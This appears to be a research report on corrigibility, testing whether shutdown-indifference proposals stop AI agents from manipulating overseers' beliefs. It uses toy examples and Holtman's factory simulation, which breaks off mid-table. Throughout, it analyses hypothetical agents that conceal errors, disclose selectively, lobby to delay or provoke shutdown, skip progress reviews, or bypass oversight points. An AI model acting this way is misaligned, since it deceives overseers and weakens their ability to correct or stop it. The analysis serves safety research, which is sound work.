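# Do shutdown-indifference methods also remove incentives to manipulate an overseer's beliefs?

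## The shutdown button and what an agent gains from the overseer's beliefs

The shutdown problem is how to build artificial agents that do useful work and do not resist when people switch them off. It is part of the study of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to cooperate when its makers try to correct it. The problem is difficult because avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, according to the summary of the theoretical literature in *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing agents' responses to shutdown requests.

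Several proposals try to stop an agent from resisting shutdown by making it indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. But people press the button because of what they believe about the agent's work, and an indifferent agent may still care about those beliefs. It could have reasons to hide a fault in its work that have nothing to do with staying switched on. Indifference might not remove those reasons, even if it stops the agent from resisting shutdown.

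### Why an ordinary agent resists

The standard model, from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), has three steps. First, the agent takes an action. Then the overseer, the person or people who watch the agent and can press the shutdown button, either presses it or doesn't. Last, the agent observes whether the button was pressed and takes a final action.

The model uses two utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to maximize that number in expectation. The task utility, U_N, is the overseer's first attempt at specifying what the agent should achieve, and it is untrusted because it may be wrong. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

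An agent built this way can resist a press of the shutdown button without any wish to survive. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. It resists only because it expects fewer paperclips if someone switches it off. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the same point with a casino bet. A coin flip that pays $100 or $10 is worth $55 on average. If a gambler can cut the top prize to $90 and in return win it three times out of four, the bet is worth $70, so the gambler accepts it. An agent that sacrifices some of its task to make a press less likely is using the same ordinary expected-value reasoning.

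Soares and colleagues prove a version of this. Compare a plain action, d, with a manipulative action, m, which does somewhat worse by U_N but lowers the chance of a press, perhaps because it deceives the overseer or physically blocks the button. Let p be the chance of a press after an action, v the task utility the agent expects if no press comes, and c the utility it gets for shutting down after a press. The manipulative action then comes out ahead by

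(p(d) − p(m)) × (v(m) − c) − (1 − p(d)) × (v(d) − v(m)).

The first product is the agent's gain from making a press less likely. The second is its loss from manipulating in cases where the overseer wouldn't have pressed the button anyway. However large that loss, some value of c is low enough for the first product to exceed it, and the agent then manipulates. If c is too high, the agent accepts a loss to bring about a press, and might do deliberate harm so that the overseer presses the button. Utility indifference, the oldest of the proposals, compensates the agent at a press with the aim of keeping the two payoffs equal.

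How far this carries over to real systems is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, can count against its own survival. The agent therefore won't necessarily try to stay on just because doing so helps with one goal. I think this is right about the general argument, but it does not apply to the model above, in which the agent cares only about U_N before the button is pressed.

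### What the five desiderata leave out

Soares and colleagues list five conditions that a combined utility function should meet:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down once someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
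5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The conditions on this list rule out deception only when it changes the chance that the button is pressed. A lie that stops the overseer from pressing the button violates the second condition, and a lie that causes a press violates the third. A lie that secures a larger budget without changing the chance of a press violates neither, and the fifth condition favours it if the larger budget serves U_N.

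The same paper's informal definition of corrigibility is wider and has four parts. The first is that the agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. The second is that the agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, a requirement that would be redundant if tolerating shutdown were enough to secure honesty. The other two concern repairing broken safety measures and preserving the programmers' ability to correct the system as it changes. The paper's conclusion also lists attempts to hide problems among the behaviours that a theory of corrigibility should rule out, whether or not the hiding involves a shutdown button.

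Later formulations mostly focused on the shutdown button. In Thornley's version, as Thorstad reports it, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad leaves non-deception outside the scope of his discussion. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) checks one agent design against six desiderata of this kind and notes that they sometimes cover less than one would like.

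The third condition is also somewhat awkward. An honest report of a serious fault makes a press more likely, so in one sense the agent that reports it causes the press. The condition allows the report but removes any reward for the press that follows, so the agent needs some other reason to report, and nothing else in the list supplies one. Thorstad drops the condition because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

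### Lying, withholding and selective disclosure

An agent can keep an overseer misinformed without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving doesn't require a statement, so a person can deceive by staying silent or by packing a bag so that others think they are going on holiday. A person can also deceive by paltering, which means making a true statement because it suggests something false. For example, someone with a doctorate might book a hotel room as "Dr." so that the staff will take them for a physician.

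An agent that has found an error in its own work can conceal it in at least three ways. It can lie by stating that it found no errors, or withhold by handing over the work without mentioning the error. It can also disclose selectively, listing the nine checks that the work passed and omitting the tenth, which it failed, so that every line of its report is true.

Philosophers disagree on whether withholding information is deception. The encyclopedia traces to Chisholm and Feehan a broad view that counts preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as deception. The objection is that a person denied information is ignorant rather than mistaken. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, also distinguishes lying, deception and withholding information. The difference between ignorance and false belief matters less for an overseer with a shutdown button than it does in ethics, because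 an overseer who does not know of an error and one who wrongly believes there is none will both tend not to press the button.

This is also why a ban on "deception" is a weak remedy. Soares and colleagues consider and reject adding a penalty for deception to the utility function. An agent that still gains from a false belief would search for ways to produce it that fall outside the penalty's definition, such as selective disclosure. A broader ban on influencing people would forbid too much, since a useful agent has to tell its overseer things. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that it is very hard to find a principled line between informing people and manipulating them. The proposals for shutdown indifference avoid drawing that line by trying to change what the agent gains from the overseer's beliefs.

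### Influence as a means and as a side effect

Suppose an agent keeps terse logs because they take less effort to write, and the overseer misses a fault when reading them. The agent has influenced the overseer's beliefs but gained nothing from doing so. It would have been just as well off if the overseer had spotted the fault and done nothing about it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make this distinction exact in *Agent Incentives*. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when, under every optimal policy, it would matter to the agent if it could choose its effect on that variable separately from all the other effects of its decision. This definition excludes side effects. They also prove that a causal diagram, a drawing with arrows from causes to effects, allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through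 the variable, to its utility.

An agent with no incentive to influence a person's beliefs may still influence them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train agents to ignore whatever they would gain through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. They note that the resulting agent may still affect that part systematically as a side effect. Their method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to be bad, a property they call stability. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, but call proving stability an open challenge.

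*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "incentive" more broadly, counting accidental side effects among an agent's incentives for influence. Definitions of deception differ in a similar way. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires that the deceiver intentionally cause the other party's decision, where intention depends on which outcomes gave the agent sufficient reason to choose its policy. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change what people do in the sender's favour. The terse logs could be deceptive only under the second definition, if the overseer's mistakes regularly happened to suit the agent. The indifference proposals are claims about incentives, so the narrower usage fits them better, and "gain" below means what the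 agent gets through the overseer's belief.

### Gain through the press and gain by other routes

The overseer's beliefs can benefit the agent by affecting whether the overseer presses the shutdown button. If the overseer thinks the work is sound, they are less likely to press it, so the agent is more likely to keep collecting task utility.

The same belief can also benefit the agent when nobody presses the button. An overseer who trusts the agent's work may check it less, give the agent more resources or oppose it less. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky describes a case with no threat of shutdown. An agent that carries out users' instructions will forecast more success if the instructions are easier, so it has a reason to influence users to give easier ones.

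Carey and Everitt (2023) make nearly the same distinction in *Human Control*. They write that the main worry in the shutdown setting is an agent that uses threats or deception, or withholds information, to avoid shutdown. They propose a condition for agents that prevents this, requiring among other things that the human ask for shutdown whenever it is needed. The condition still allows other manipulation. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more compute. Letting this agent continue is good on balance, so a human who is paying proper attention has no need to stop it.

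In a causal diagram, the two kinds of gain are two paths from the agent's decision through the overseer's belief to the agent's utility. After the belief, one path goes through the press of the shutdown button, and the other goes through checks, budgets or instructions. If a method cuts only the first path, the second still satisfies the test from *Agent Incentives*, so the agent may still have an incentive to control the belief. Whether it does, and in which direction, depends on the probabilities and utilities in the model.

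### The reporting example

A small example, constructed for this report, lets us compare the proposals on the same numbers.

An agent has finished part of a task and finds an error in its earlier work. U_N does not account for the error because its designer did not think of it, but the overseer would care. The agent can report the error or conceal it, and the arithmetic is the same whether it conceals the error by lying, staying silent or disclosing selectively. The probability that the overseer presses the shutdown button is 0.6 after a report and 0.1 after concealment, since the overseer may still press it for an unrelated reason. If the overseer does not press the button, the task is worth 10 to the agent after concealment and x after a report.

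The value of x depends on how an overseer who knows of the error, and still lets the work go on, behaves. There are three versions:

- x = 10: the report has no effect except on the chance of a press.
- x = 9: the overseer orders extra checks, which cost the agent time.
- x = 12: the overseer helps, and the task goes better than it would have done.

For an ordinary maximiser, a press is worth 0. Concealing gives it 0.9 × 10 = 9, and reporting gives it 0.4 × x, which is 4, 3.6 or 4.8 in the three versions. It therefore conceals in all three, even the one in which the overseer would have helped. It would report only if the help raised x above 22.5.

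The formula from *Corrigibility* splits the advantage of concealing into the two kinds of gain:

| Version | Conceal | Report | Advantage of concealing | Through the press | By other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other effect (x = 10) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Costly checks (x = 9) | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Help (x = 12) | 9 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5 | −0.8 |

The gain through the press is 0.5 × 10 = 5 every time: concealment makes a press less likely by 0.5, and an unpressed task is then worth 10. The last column is 0.4 × (10 − x), the difference in task value weighted by the chance that a report goes unpressed. (One can do the split in the other order, valuing the change in the chance of a press at x instead of 10. The entries for x = 9 then become 4.5 and 0.9, and those for x = 12 become 6 and −1.8, but no sign changes.)

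Soares and colleagues analyse manipulation in which the agent gives up some U_N to make a press less likely, and they warn that such a sacrifice is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Only the version with help has this form. The version with costly checks illustrates the warning, because concealment there does not lower U_N. It saves 1 unit of task utility whenever the work continues, and would do so even if the agent had no shutdown button.

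## Utility indifference: paying the agent for what it loses at shutdown

The idea of compensating an agent for its own shutdown comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a short technical report. It describes a person who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. A capable AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do this, because any plan to defect is simpler, and so more likely to succeed, without that step.

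An indifferent AI may still defect. Armstrong hopes only that, if it does, it will leave the explosives alone so that the person can use them. He does not argue that it would cooperate or be honest.

The designers can't simply set the two utilities equal by hand. They would have to know how much the AI values defection, and if they knew that, they could lower the value directly. Armstrong instead corrects the utilities with a formula. Take a random event X that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and does nothing if it comes out as 0. Group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1 and U₀ the average where X = 0. Every world w where X = 1 then gets the corrected utility

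v(w) = u(w) − U₁ + U₀.

The average of v over those worlds is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as in the worlds where nothing explodes. So until X happens, the probability of an explosion doesn't affect the agent's decisions.

*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum post on the proposal, considers getting the same behaviour by making the AI believe that the explosion cannot happen. But the AI would then have to believe impossible things, and it might work out that people had influenced its beliefs, and why. Because it would still prefer not to explode, it might act to change its beliefs back.

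Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X because its probability stays constant. An overseer's decision to press a button is different because the agent's own reports can change it. Much of the trouble with later versions of utility indifference comes from replacing Armstrong's random event with a person's decision.

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent has a reason to manipulate the learning process, because it judges its future values by its current ones. In the same year, Soares, Armstrong and colleagues adapted the technique to the shutdown button.

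### Why a fixed reward fails

Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorems 1 and 2 that a fixed shutdown utility, c, can be so low that the agent prevents a press or so high that it provokes one. In the reporting example, a value in between is hard to find. Concealing the error is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1c to the agent, and reporting it is worth 0.4x + 0.6c, so the agent conceals whenever c is below 18 − 0.8x. That threshold is 10 if the report has no side effects, 10.8 if it leads to costly checks and 8.4 if it leads to help. To choose c, the designer would have to know in advance how the overseer will react to an error that nobody foresaw.

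Setting the reward too high makes the agent report errors whether or not they exist. With c = 20 and costly checks, the agent gets 11 for concealing an error and 15.6 for reporting it, so it reports. But it also gets 15.6 instead of 11 if it invents an error and the overseer believes the report and reacts in the same way.

In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues can escape the dilemma by setting c to the most task utility the agent could get without a press. They add in a footnote that a value close to this may be enough if manipulation is hard, but that c must be closer the easier manipulation gets. An agent that is good at persuading people would therefore need a reward set very precisely.

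Even a reward that exactly offsets what the agent loses at shutdown can become wrong when the agent's prospects change. An agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from a press of the shutdown button, and one whose plans collapse has something to gain from it. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A red box holds $50. The gambler gets the red box if anyone presses a button within five minutes, and otherwise gets the blue one. Both boxes are worth $50 on average, so the gambler doesn't care about the button. Then the attendant uncovers the coin. If it shows tails, the gambler wants someone to press the button, and if it shows heads, the gambler wants to stop them.

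An agent can stop being indifferent to shutdown when it learns whether its work contains an error. Suppose the work is worth 10 if it is sound and 4 if it is faulty, with equal chances, and the designer sets the reward for shutdown at the average, 7. The agent then prefers shutdown if it finds a fault, and prefers to keep running if it finds the work sound.

### An agent that seeks shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, deliberately take the high side of the dilemma by proposing an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. To get useful work from it, designers put obstacles between the AI and its shutdown button. In one example, the button is in a safe that the AI could open by cracking cryptographic codes, and people offer it access in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the skill against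 anyone.

The authors accept that such an AI may manipulate people into shutting it down. For example, an AI meant to make cute pictures of animals might make disturbing ones until somebody turns it off. They think the risk is manageable because this failure ends with the AI switched off, so the designers can change the setup and try again. They also suggest a "slow shutdown", which would reduce the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, without turning it off completely. This would make misbehaving a worse way for the AI to get shut down than doing its task.

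This answer seems to work better for open provocation than for concealment. People notice disturbing pictures and can respond to them. But if an overseer opens the safe once they believe a task is complete, the AI may reach its goal sooner by hiding an error than by fixing it. If the concealment succeeds, the designers don't find out, so they have no reason to improve the setup. Goldstein and Robinson themselves describe an AI that was supposed to pick up a simulated ball but instead held its hand in front of it so that people thought it had grasped the ball.

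### The correction term

Soares and colleagues replace the fixed reward with one that depends on what the agent does. If no press comes, the agent gets U_N as before. After a press, it gets U_S plus a correction, f(a), where a is the action it took before the press:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

Here E[U_N | no press; a] is the task utility the agent expects from action a when no press comes. The correction adds this term to make up for what the agent loses at shutdown, and subtracts whatever the agent expects to get from shutting down. If an action leads to 10 units of task utility without a press, and shutting down is worth 3, the correction is 7, so the agent gets 10 either way.

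By the time the agent chooses its final action after a press, f is a constant. Adding a constant to every option doesn't change which one is best, so the agent maximises U_S (Theorem 3) and therefore shuts down. This also means the definition of f isn't circular. Although f depends on what the agent will do after a press, and the agent's utility function includes f, the value of f doesn't affect that choice.

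Theorem 4 concerns the choice before the press. Let V be the task utility that the agent expects from an action if no press comes, and p the chance of a press. After a press, the agent expects

E[U_S | press; a] + f(a) = E[U_S | press; a] + V − E[U_S | press; a] = V.

Its overall expected utility is therefore (1 − p) × V + p × V = V, which doesn't depend on the chance of a press. The agent chooses the action with the highest V, and it won't give up any task utility to make a press more or less likely.

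*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares utility indifference to a game in which a gambler divides $100 between a red and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one the gambler gets. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one, so the gambler should put all the money in the red box and ignore the coin. Similarly, Soares and colleagues state in Theorem 5 that, before a press, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes the shutdown button won't be pressed, although the agent doesn't actually hold that false belief.

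### The reporting example under utility indifference

Under Theorem 4, the agent's choice in the reporting example depends only on the value of its work when the button is not pressed, which is 10 after concealment and x after a report. The press probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 no longer matter.

| Version | Conceal | Report | Ordinary maximiser | Utility-indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other effect (x = 10) | 10 | 10 | Conceals | Has no preference |
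| Costly checks (x = 9) | 10 | 9 | Conceals | Conceals |
| Help (x = 12) | 10 | 12 | Conceals | Reports |

Utility indifference removes the gain through the press, which was 5 in every version. In the version with help, the ordinary maximiser conceals the error to avoid a press, while the indifferent agent reports it and gets the help.

In the version where checks reduce task utility, however, the agent still conceals the error. Its gain from concealment, apart from any gain from avoiding a press, rises from 0.4 to 1. An ordinary maximiser counts the loss from checks only in the 40% of cases where a report doesn't lead to a press. The indifferent agent counts it in full, because its compensation after a press also falls if the checks would have made its unpressed work less valuable. It would give up any amount of task utility below 1 unit to keep the overseer from learning about the error.

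Goldstein and Robinson say the main advantage of utility indifference over their own proposal is that it avoids manipulation. They mean manipulating people into pressing the button, and Theorem 4 does remove the reward for doing that when it would hurt the agent's performance on its task. It doesn't protect against an agent that misleads its overseer to avoid an inspection.

In the version with no side effects, the agent gains nothing by either concealing or reporting the error, so the two options are tied. In practice, writing a report usually takes some effort, and if that effort lowers the agent's task utility by even 0.01 units, the agent stays silent. A rule that breaks ties in favour of disclosure would not help, because the options would no longer be tied.

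Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a more general problem with ties. (In CIRL, an agent learns what a human values, partly from the human's instructions.) Carey notes that if an agent stays precisely indifferent to shutdown, its choice of action will often be undefined. One could tell it to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent, and so defer, whenever shutting down was an option, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

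### Managing the news

The agent maximises the average value of its work over the cases where no press comes. It can therefore raise that average without improving the work, by arranging for a press in the bad cases so that they no longer count.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 units of utility if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so if it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10, and the agent would be compensated with that amount after a press. The coin would still land tails half the time, but the agent builds the arm because it would then get 10 either way.

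They call this managing the news, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but leave the details to future work. The arm also makes reckless bets attractive. If a gamble pays 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise pays nothing, an agent with an arm that presses the button after every loss values the gamble at 100 and would choose it over a certain 10.

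An agent that can't press its own shutdown button may get the overseer to press it instead. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent may commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets a disappointing result, so that the overseer presses the button in just those cases. The agent could achieve the same effect less drastically by telling the overseer about the disappointing result.

We can see how this affects disclosure by changing the reporting example so that U_N does take the error into account. An error occurs with probability 0.5. If the button is not pressed, the agent's work is worth 10 to it when there is no error and 4 when there is one. A report changes only the chance of a press, which is again 0.6 after a report and 0.1 otherwise. The agent must commit to a policy before it knows whether there is an error.

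If its policy is always to conceal errors, a press is equally likely with and without one. The unpressed cases are then an even mixture, with an average value of 7. If its policy is to report errors, the average is

(0.5 × 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 5.3 / 0.65 ≈ 8.15.

Reporting does better because it leads the overseer to press the button in many of the cases with an error. Of the cases where the overseer doesn't press it, about 69% are free of errors, up from 50%.

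So managing the news can make an agent more open with its overseer. But the agent gains from the button press that follows a report, not from the report's accuracy. If it could raise the chance of a press from 0.6 to 0.9 by making the error sound worse than it is, its score would rise from 8.15 to 9.4. If it could make a press certain, it would score 10, because every case without a press would be error-free. It would score 10 even if it made errors nine times out of ten, so it would no longer have a reason to avoid them.

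The incentive to report also depends on when the agent's compensation is set. In a footnote, Soares and colleagues say that an agent with many steps would need a separate correction for every partial history (the sequence of actions and observations so far). An agent that has already found the error would then get a correction based on work worth 4. It would score 4 whether it reports or conceals the error, so it would be indifferent between the two. Before finding the error, it would value both policies at 7. The advantage of reporting therefore comes from compensation that still reflects what the agent expected before it knew about the error.

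### When the overseer would press on good news

U_N may be wrong, so the agent may regard something as good news that would alarm its overseer. An agent that manages the news then has a reason not to disclose it. Soares and colleagues reverse their coin example by starting with an arm that presses the button if the coin lands heads. The button then stays unpressed only after tails, which is worth nothing to the agent. The agent removes the arm because doing so raises its score to 5.

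The same thing can happen with a report. Suppose that with a probability of 0.5 the agent finds a shortcut that U_N rates highly but the overseer would object to, perhaps because it skips a safety test. Unpressed work is worth 10 with the shortcut and 4 without it. If the agent's policy is to disclose the shortcut, the chance of a press is 0.6 when it has found one and 0.1 when it hasn't, and its score is

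(0.5 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 4) / 0.65 = 3.8 / 0.65 ≈ 5.85.

If it hides the shortcut, the chance of a press is 0.1 in both cases and its score is 7. It therefore hides it.

The agent could also try to change the overseer's attitude. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent in this position would have an incentive to modify its programmers so that they no longer press the button in response to such news. In the example, persuading the overseer to tolerate shortcuts lowers the chance of a press after disclosure to 0.1, so the agent again scores 7, the same as if it had hidden them. It could score higher still by persuading the overseer that a missing shortcut signals trouble. If the overseer then presses the button with probability 0.6 when there is no shortcut and 0.1 when there is one, the agent's score is about 8.15.

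As with the error, these differences vanish if the agent gets a new correction after finding the shortcut. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to reveal faults that U_N already penalises and to hide faults that U_N wrongly scores as successes. The overseer most needs to know about the wrongly scored faults, because the shutdown button exists in case U_N is wrong.

### Compensation that the agent can avoid needing

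Theorem 4 assumes that the overseer always gets the chance to press the button. Carey considers an agent that can avoid any situation where the button can be pressed. In his example, the agent's reward function contains an error 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the agent heads for an outcome that it values at 54 and the human values at −50. The human can order a shutdown only if the agent enters the "button state", and the agent always obeys an order it gets there.

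Carey gives this agent what he calls a very naive form of utility indifference. For shutting down, the agent receives whatever it would expect to receive once it has reached the button state. This makes it indifferent, in that state, to whether the human shuts it down. But the compensation doesn't affect its earlier decision about whether to enter the state.

The outcome then depends on a very small difference in the agent's payoff. If going around the button state lowers that payoff, the agent goes through it, and the human can stop the agent when necessary and expects a payoff of 0.9. If going around slightly raises the agent's payoff, the agent goes around, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected payoff. Carey suggests that going around might benefit the agent because it finds another use for the button's physical or computational resources.

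A progress review could be a button state of this kind if the overseer only presses the button after looking through the agent's work. Suppose the agent can save an hour by arranging its schedule so that the review never happens. An agent that is indifferent to a press would still skip the review to save the hour, and the overseer would lose both the information and the chance to act on it.

Carey also considers setting the compensation equal to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. This removes the agent's reason to bypass the button state but creates the ties described above, a problem he leaves unresolved.

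### Faults that matter only after a press

An agent that acts as though the shutdown button will never be pressed also puts no value on what happens after a press. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. But it won't if this takes any extra time or computing power, even if U_S severely penalises machines that keep running.

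The penalty has no effect because the correction term cancels it. Unsafe machines lower the utility the agent expects from U_S after a press, and f rises by the same amount. Arbital traces the problem to the correction's minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, and notes that the agent behaves as if it did not care about shutdown utility. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* has a similar example, in which an agent that coordinates drones lets them fall out of the sky because landing them safely would have required some sacrifice beforehand.

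This also affects disclosure. If the agent knows that the machines won't stop, it has nothing to gain from fixing the fault, because the fault doesn't affect U_N unless someone presses the button. Telling the overseer would take time and might lead to a request for repairs. The agent therefore has a small incentive, and no opposing one, to say nothing about a fault in the mechanism that the overseer is relying on.

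### The conflict with sensible betting

One might hope to find a better correction term that keeps the agent indifferent to a press without making it act as though a press were impossible. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, shows that there is a limit to this. The proof, which appeared as a forum post, concerns two conditions that one might want an agent to meet:

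- Weak indifference: if one action leads to higher expected utility than another both when an event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. It won't pay to change the chance of the event.
- Sane pure bets: if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

The proof uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland. An agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on who will win. A winning bet pays 1, but the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. He is also a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender and has only a 0.1 chance of winning.

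| Courier goes to | Bet on | If Northland wins | If Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose a courier in Northland carries a bet on Northland. Sensible betting favours switching the bet to Southland, which raises the expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8. Weak indifference then favours sending the same bet to Southland, since this saves the fee whoever wins. But Northland is now likely to win, so sensible betting favours switching the bet to Northland. Weak indifference then favours sending that bet to Northland, which again saves the fee. This is the original option, so the agent prefers each option to the one before it, in a circle. Audere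 shows that one can construct a problem like this for any utility function that doesn't assign all outcomes the same value.

The agent designed by Soares and colleagues stays indifferent to shutdown, but it makes bad bets. In Audere's example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can bet on whether anyone will press its shutdown button. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. It stays sealed until long afterwards, so it can't affect whether the button is pressed. The agent accepts the bet no matter how likely a press is.

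Handover notes are a more ordinary example of the same kind of bet. Suppose the agent in the reporting example has reported its error, so the chance of a press is 0.6. It could now give up 0.1 units of task utility to write notes that would let someone else finish the work after a press. Finishing the work would add 5 units as measured by U_N. The notes don't affect the chance of a press, and they would raise expected task utility by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 2.96. The agent doesn't write them, because when no press comes they only lower its utility. The overseer then knows less about the work, even though the agent wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

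Audere concludes that a solution to the shutdown problem has to violate at least one of the two conditions, and should do so in limited ways that don't make the agent unsafe. A commenter on the post questions whether sane pure bets is a good condition. For example, an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence could carry out careful studies in cooperation with people, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the chance of a press is the same in both cases, and close to zero, the condition requires the AI to choose the virus because it gets more task utility that way.

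## Holtman's safety layer and the simulated factory

Under the correction term from *Corrigibility*, the agent can manage the news because its compensation depends on what it expects if the button is not pressed. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019, revised 2020) removes that condition. Holtman also wrote a simulator in which the agent can influence the people who control the button, so we can see when it does.

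### Compensation at the moment of the press

Holtman's agent collects a reward in each time step and maximises the total, giving less weight to later rewards. The reward function R_N applies before a press and R_S applies after it. They play the roles of U_N and U_S. The agent knows the exact probabilities of what will follow each action, including what people will do. Its reward function is part of the simulated world, so the agent or something else could change it.

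In the step when the press happens, the agent gets an extra payment:

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S).

Here V(R_N) is the reward an agent would collect from then on if it ignored the press and kept maximising R_N, and V(R_S) is the reward it would collect if it maximised R_S. As in the earlier design, the added reward exactly equals the reward the agent loses at the press.

The calculation starts from the actual state of the world, so pressing the button can't remove a bad outcome from the average. With Holtman's compensating term, every policy in the earlier examples of managing the news scores 7.

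Holtman simulates a gamble that either doubles the factory's output for one step or reduces it to zero. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button after a loss. Under the older correction, the agent gambles even with a 30% chance of winning. Under Holtman's, it refuses at 40%, has no preference at 50% and gambles at 60%. But when it gambles, it also builds the arm, because building it takes no resources in this simulation. Holtman counts this as violating the condition against causing a button press.

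Small changes to the formula can restore the agent's incentive to influence people. One variant Holtman tested calculates the compensation from one step before the button press. If the agent built nine petrol cars in that step, the variant values them at 2 each under R_N and subtracts their value of −2 each under R_S, giving a bonus of 36. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the bonus sooner.

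### What the proofs cover

Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like an R_S maximiser after a button press and like an R_N maximiser before one. These results correspond to the first and fifth conditions of Soares and colleagues. The conditions against preventing or causing a press have weaker support. Holtman argues that the agent will meet them if R_N itself gives it no reason to interfere with the button and if interfering uses resources.

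The proofs apply to what Holtman calls non-hostile universes, which satisfy three constraints:

- The agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact. This excludes the "Unstoppable Weasel", which chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does. It also excludes the "Bribal Cat", which offers the agent free petrol cars for deleting the correction. In the simulation, the agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the price to about 5,000 cars.
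- A reward function gives the same score to the same events, whichever reward function the agent has.
- The rest of the world behaves in the same way, whichever reward function the agent has. This excludes a device that detects R_S in the agent's computer and then sabotages the production of electric cars. Such a device would lower V(R_S), and so raise the payment, without ever going off in reality.

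In Holtman's model, people are part of the physical world, so the last constraint also seems to exclude an overseer who inspects the agent's reward function and reacts to it. The paper's appendix gives an improved correction that needs only a version of the first constraint.

None of the constraints requires the overseer to be well informed. The proofs would still hold even if the agent could easily deceive everyone about its work.

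### Lobbying in the car factory

In Holtman's main simulation, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step, it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. The people are gradually turning against petrol cars. If the agent doesn't influence them, they press a button at the end of the sixth step to stop petrol production. A petrol car is worth 2 before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1.

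The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later button press. Its lobbying power is the number of steps one act of lobbying moves the press.

Without the correction, the agent lobbies for a later press. At the five powers below, it delays the press beyond the end of the run:

| Lobbying power | Steps spent lobbying | Share of the 25 steps |
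|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 | 52% |
| 2 | 10 | 40% |
| 3 | 7 | 28% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% |
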